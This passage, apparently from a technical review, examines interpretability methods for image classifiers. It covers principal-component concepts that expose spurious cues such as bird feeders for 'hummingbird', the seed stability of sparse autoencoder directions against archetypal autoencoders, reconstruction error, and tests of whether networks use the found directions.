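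One component for "hummingbird" showed a bird feeder. The researchers then searched for photographs that contained such a cue but not the object. Several standard classifiers labelled photographs of feeders as "hummingbird", graffiti as "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves as "koala".

#### Why they changed the units

Neuhaus and colleagues argue that a class's top channels often repeat one another. They checked this on Singla and Feizi's network. For "badger", three of the top five channels had the same five top images. For "groom", four channels had similar images, yet crowd workers had judged three to be spurious and one to be part of the object. Different principal components for "groom" showed brides, ceiling lights and trees. Perpendicular components should repeat one another less, but some still did, as with tree trunks for "lumbermill".

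The components combine channels, but they are also ranked differently, by variation instead of average contribution. A feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images. If a channel contributes 1.0 on those images and nothing on the rest, its average is 0.15, and it ranks below a channel that always contributes 0.5. Ranking by variation would reverse the order. Some of the improvement might therefore be available without combining channels. Ranking single channels by the variance of their contributions would test this.

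Neuhaus and colleagues also used directions to correct predictions, by subtracting the positive contributions of spurious components from the logit without changing the network. They measured how often an image of the object got a higher class probability than an image with only the spurious cue. In the network where they found the components, this rate rose from 63.0% to 76.3%, while accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. To transfer the correction to another network, they find the direction in that network that varies most closely with each spurious component. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the improvement was much smaller, from 85.1% to 86.0%.

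### Are the directions real?

#### Different runs, different directions

Retraining a sparse autoencoder on the same activations can give a different set of directions, and so a different explanation of the same prediction. Fel and colleagues measured how much the directions changed between two runs that differed only in their random seed. They paired the directions from one run with those from the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. The table gives the results for DINOv2.

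| Method | Stability | Variance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder (TopK) | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.927 | 89.3% |

In one example, the second most important direction for "rabbit" in one run had a similarity of at most 0.58 to any direction in another run, so someone using the other run would have explained the prediction differently.

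The archetypal autoencoder addresses this by keeping directions close to real data. It builds them from 32,000 cluster centres $C$ of the activations:

$$D^\top=MC+\Lambda.$$

Each row of $M$ contains no negative numbers and sums to 1, so each row of $MC$ is a weighted average of the centres. The correction $\Lambda$ lets the directions move slightly away from these averages. This brought stability up to the level of NMF with almost no loss of variance.

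Some of the stability may come from how the directions are initialised. In the published code, each direction starts at one of the cluster centres, so runs that share the centres start with the same directions. Agreement between runs also doesn't show that the directions are correct, since a method could produce the same wrong directions every time.

A test with known answers gives better evidence. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether each object had a direction that was active only when the object was present. On ResNet-50, the relaxed archetypal autoencoder scored 96.0% and the TopK autoencoder scored 81.5%. If all objects were equally common, always answering "absent" would score 56% for sets of 9 and 80% for sets of 20, so the TopK autoencoder's score is only slightly above this baseline for the largest sets.

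#### What the reconstruction leaves out

The error is harder to remove. Listing its contribution keeps the total correct without showing what the missing part represents. A full set of principal components leaves no error, but people may not be able to interpret the later components. DUNE's subunits also leave no error, but their advantage over sparse autoencoders was smaller on a convolutional network.

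Researchers can calculate the error's contribution for each photograph and reject explanations in which it is large. In the two-channel example, the explanation would leave out 27% of the score, which is probably too much to support a claim about the main reason for a prediction.

#### Whether the network uses them

A classifier trained on a layer's activations can find a direction for stripes even if later layers don't use that information. At the last layer, such a direction contributes nothing to a class's logit if it is perpendicular to the class weights. But a nonzero contribution doesn't prove that a direction is meaningful, because almost any random direction also contributes to the logit, and removing its component from the activations changes the logit by exactly the predicted amount. Removal tests at the last layer therefore need to compare the direction with random ones, as TCAV's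 significance test does.

Fel and colleagues instead measured how closely the best direction for each class matched the class's weights. On ResNet-50, the average cosine similarity was at most 0.33 for the TopK autoencoder and 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal autoencoder. A higher similarity isn't always better, because a direction with a similarity of 1 would just duplicate the class score and wouldn't explain what the network had recognised.

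Elisha and colleagues compared concept directions with the gradient of the class logit and found an average similarity of 0.28 on ResNet-50, versus 0.20 to 0.23 for earlier methods. For comparison, if ten perpendicular concepts supported a class equally, each would have a similarity of only 0.32, while a random direction in a layer of 2,048 channels would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

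Single channels have one advantage in this respect, since a ReLU acts on each channel separately and so the network computes them as distinct units. If Cammarata is right that most of them are readable, directions may be more useful for grouping channels than for replacing them. But there is still reason to trust a direction if it leads to a new prediction that proves correct. The "bird feeder" component implied that the network would label feeders without birds "hummingbird", and Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed this with ten photographs they had collected without using the component or any network's predictions. Their network labelled six of them "hummingbird" before the correction and three after it.
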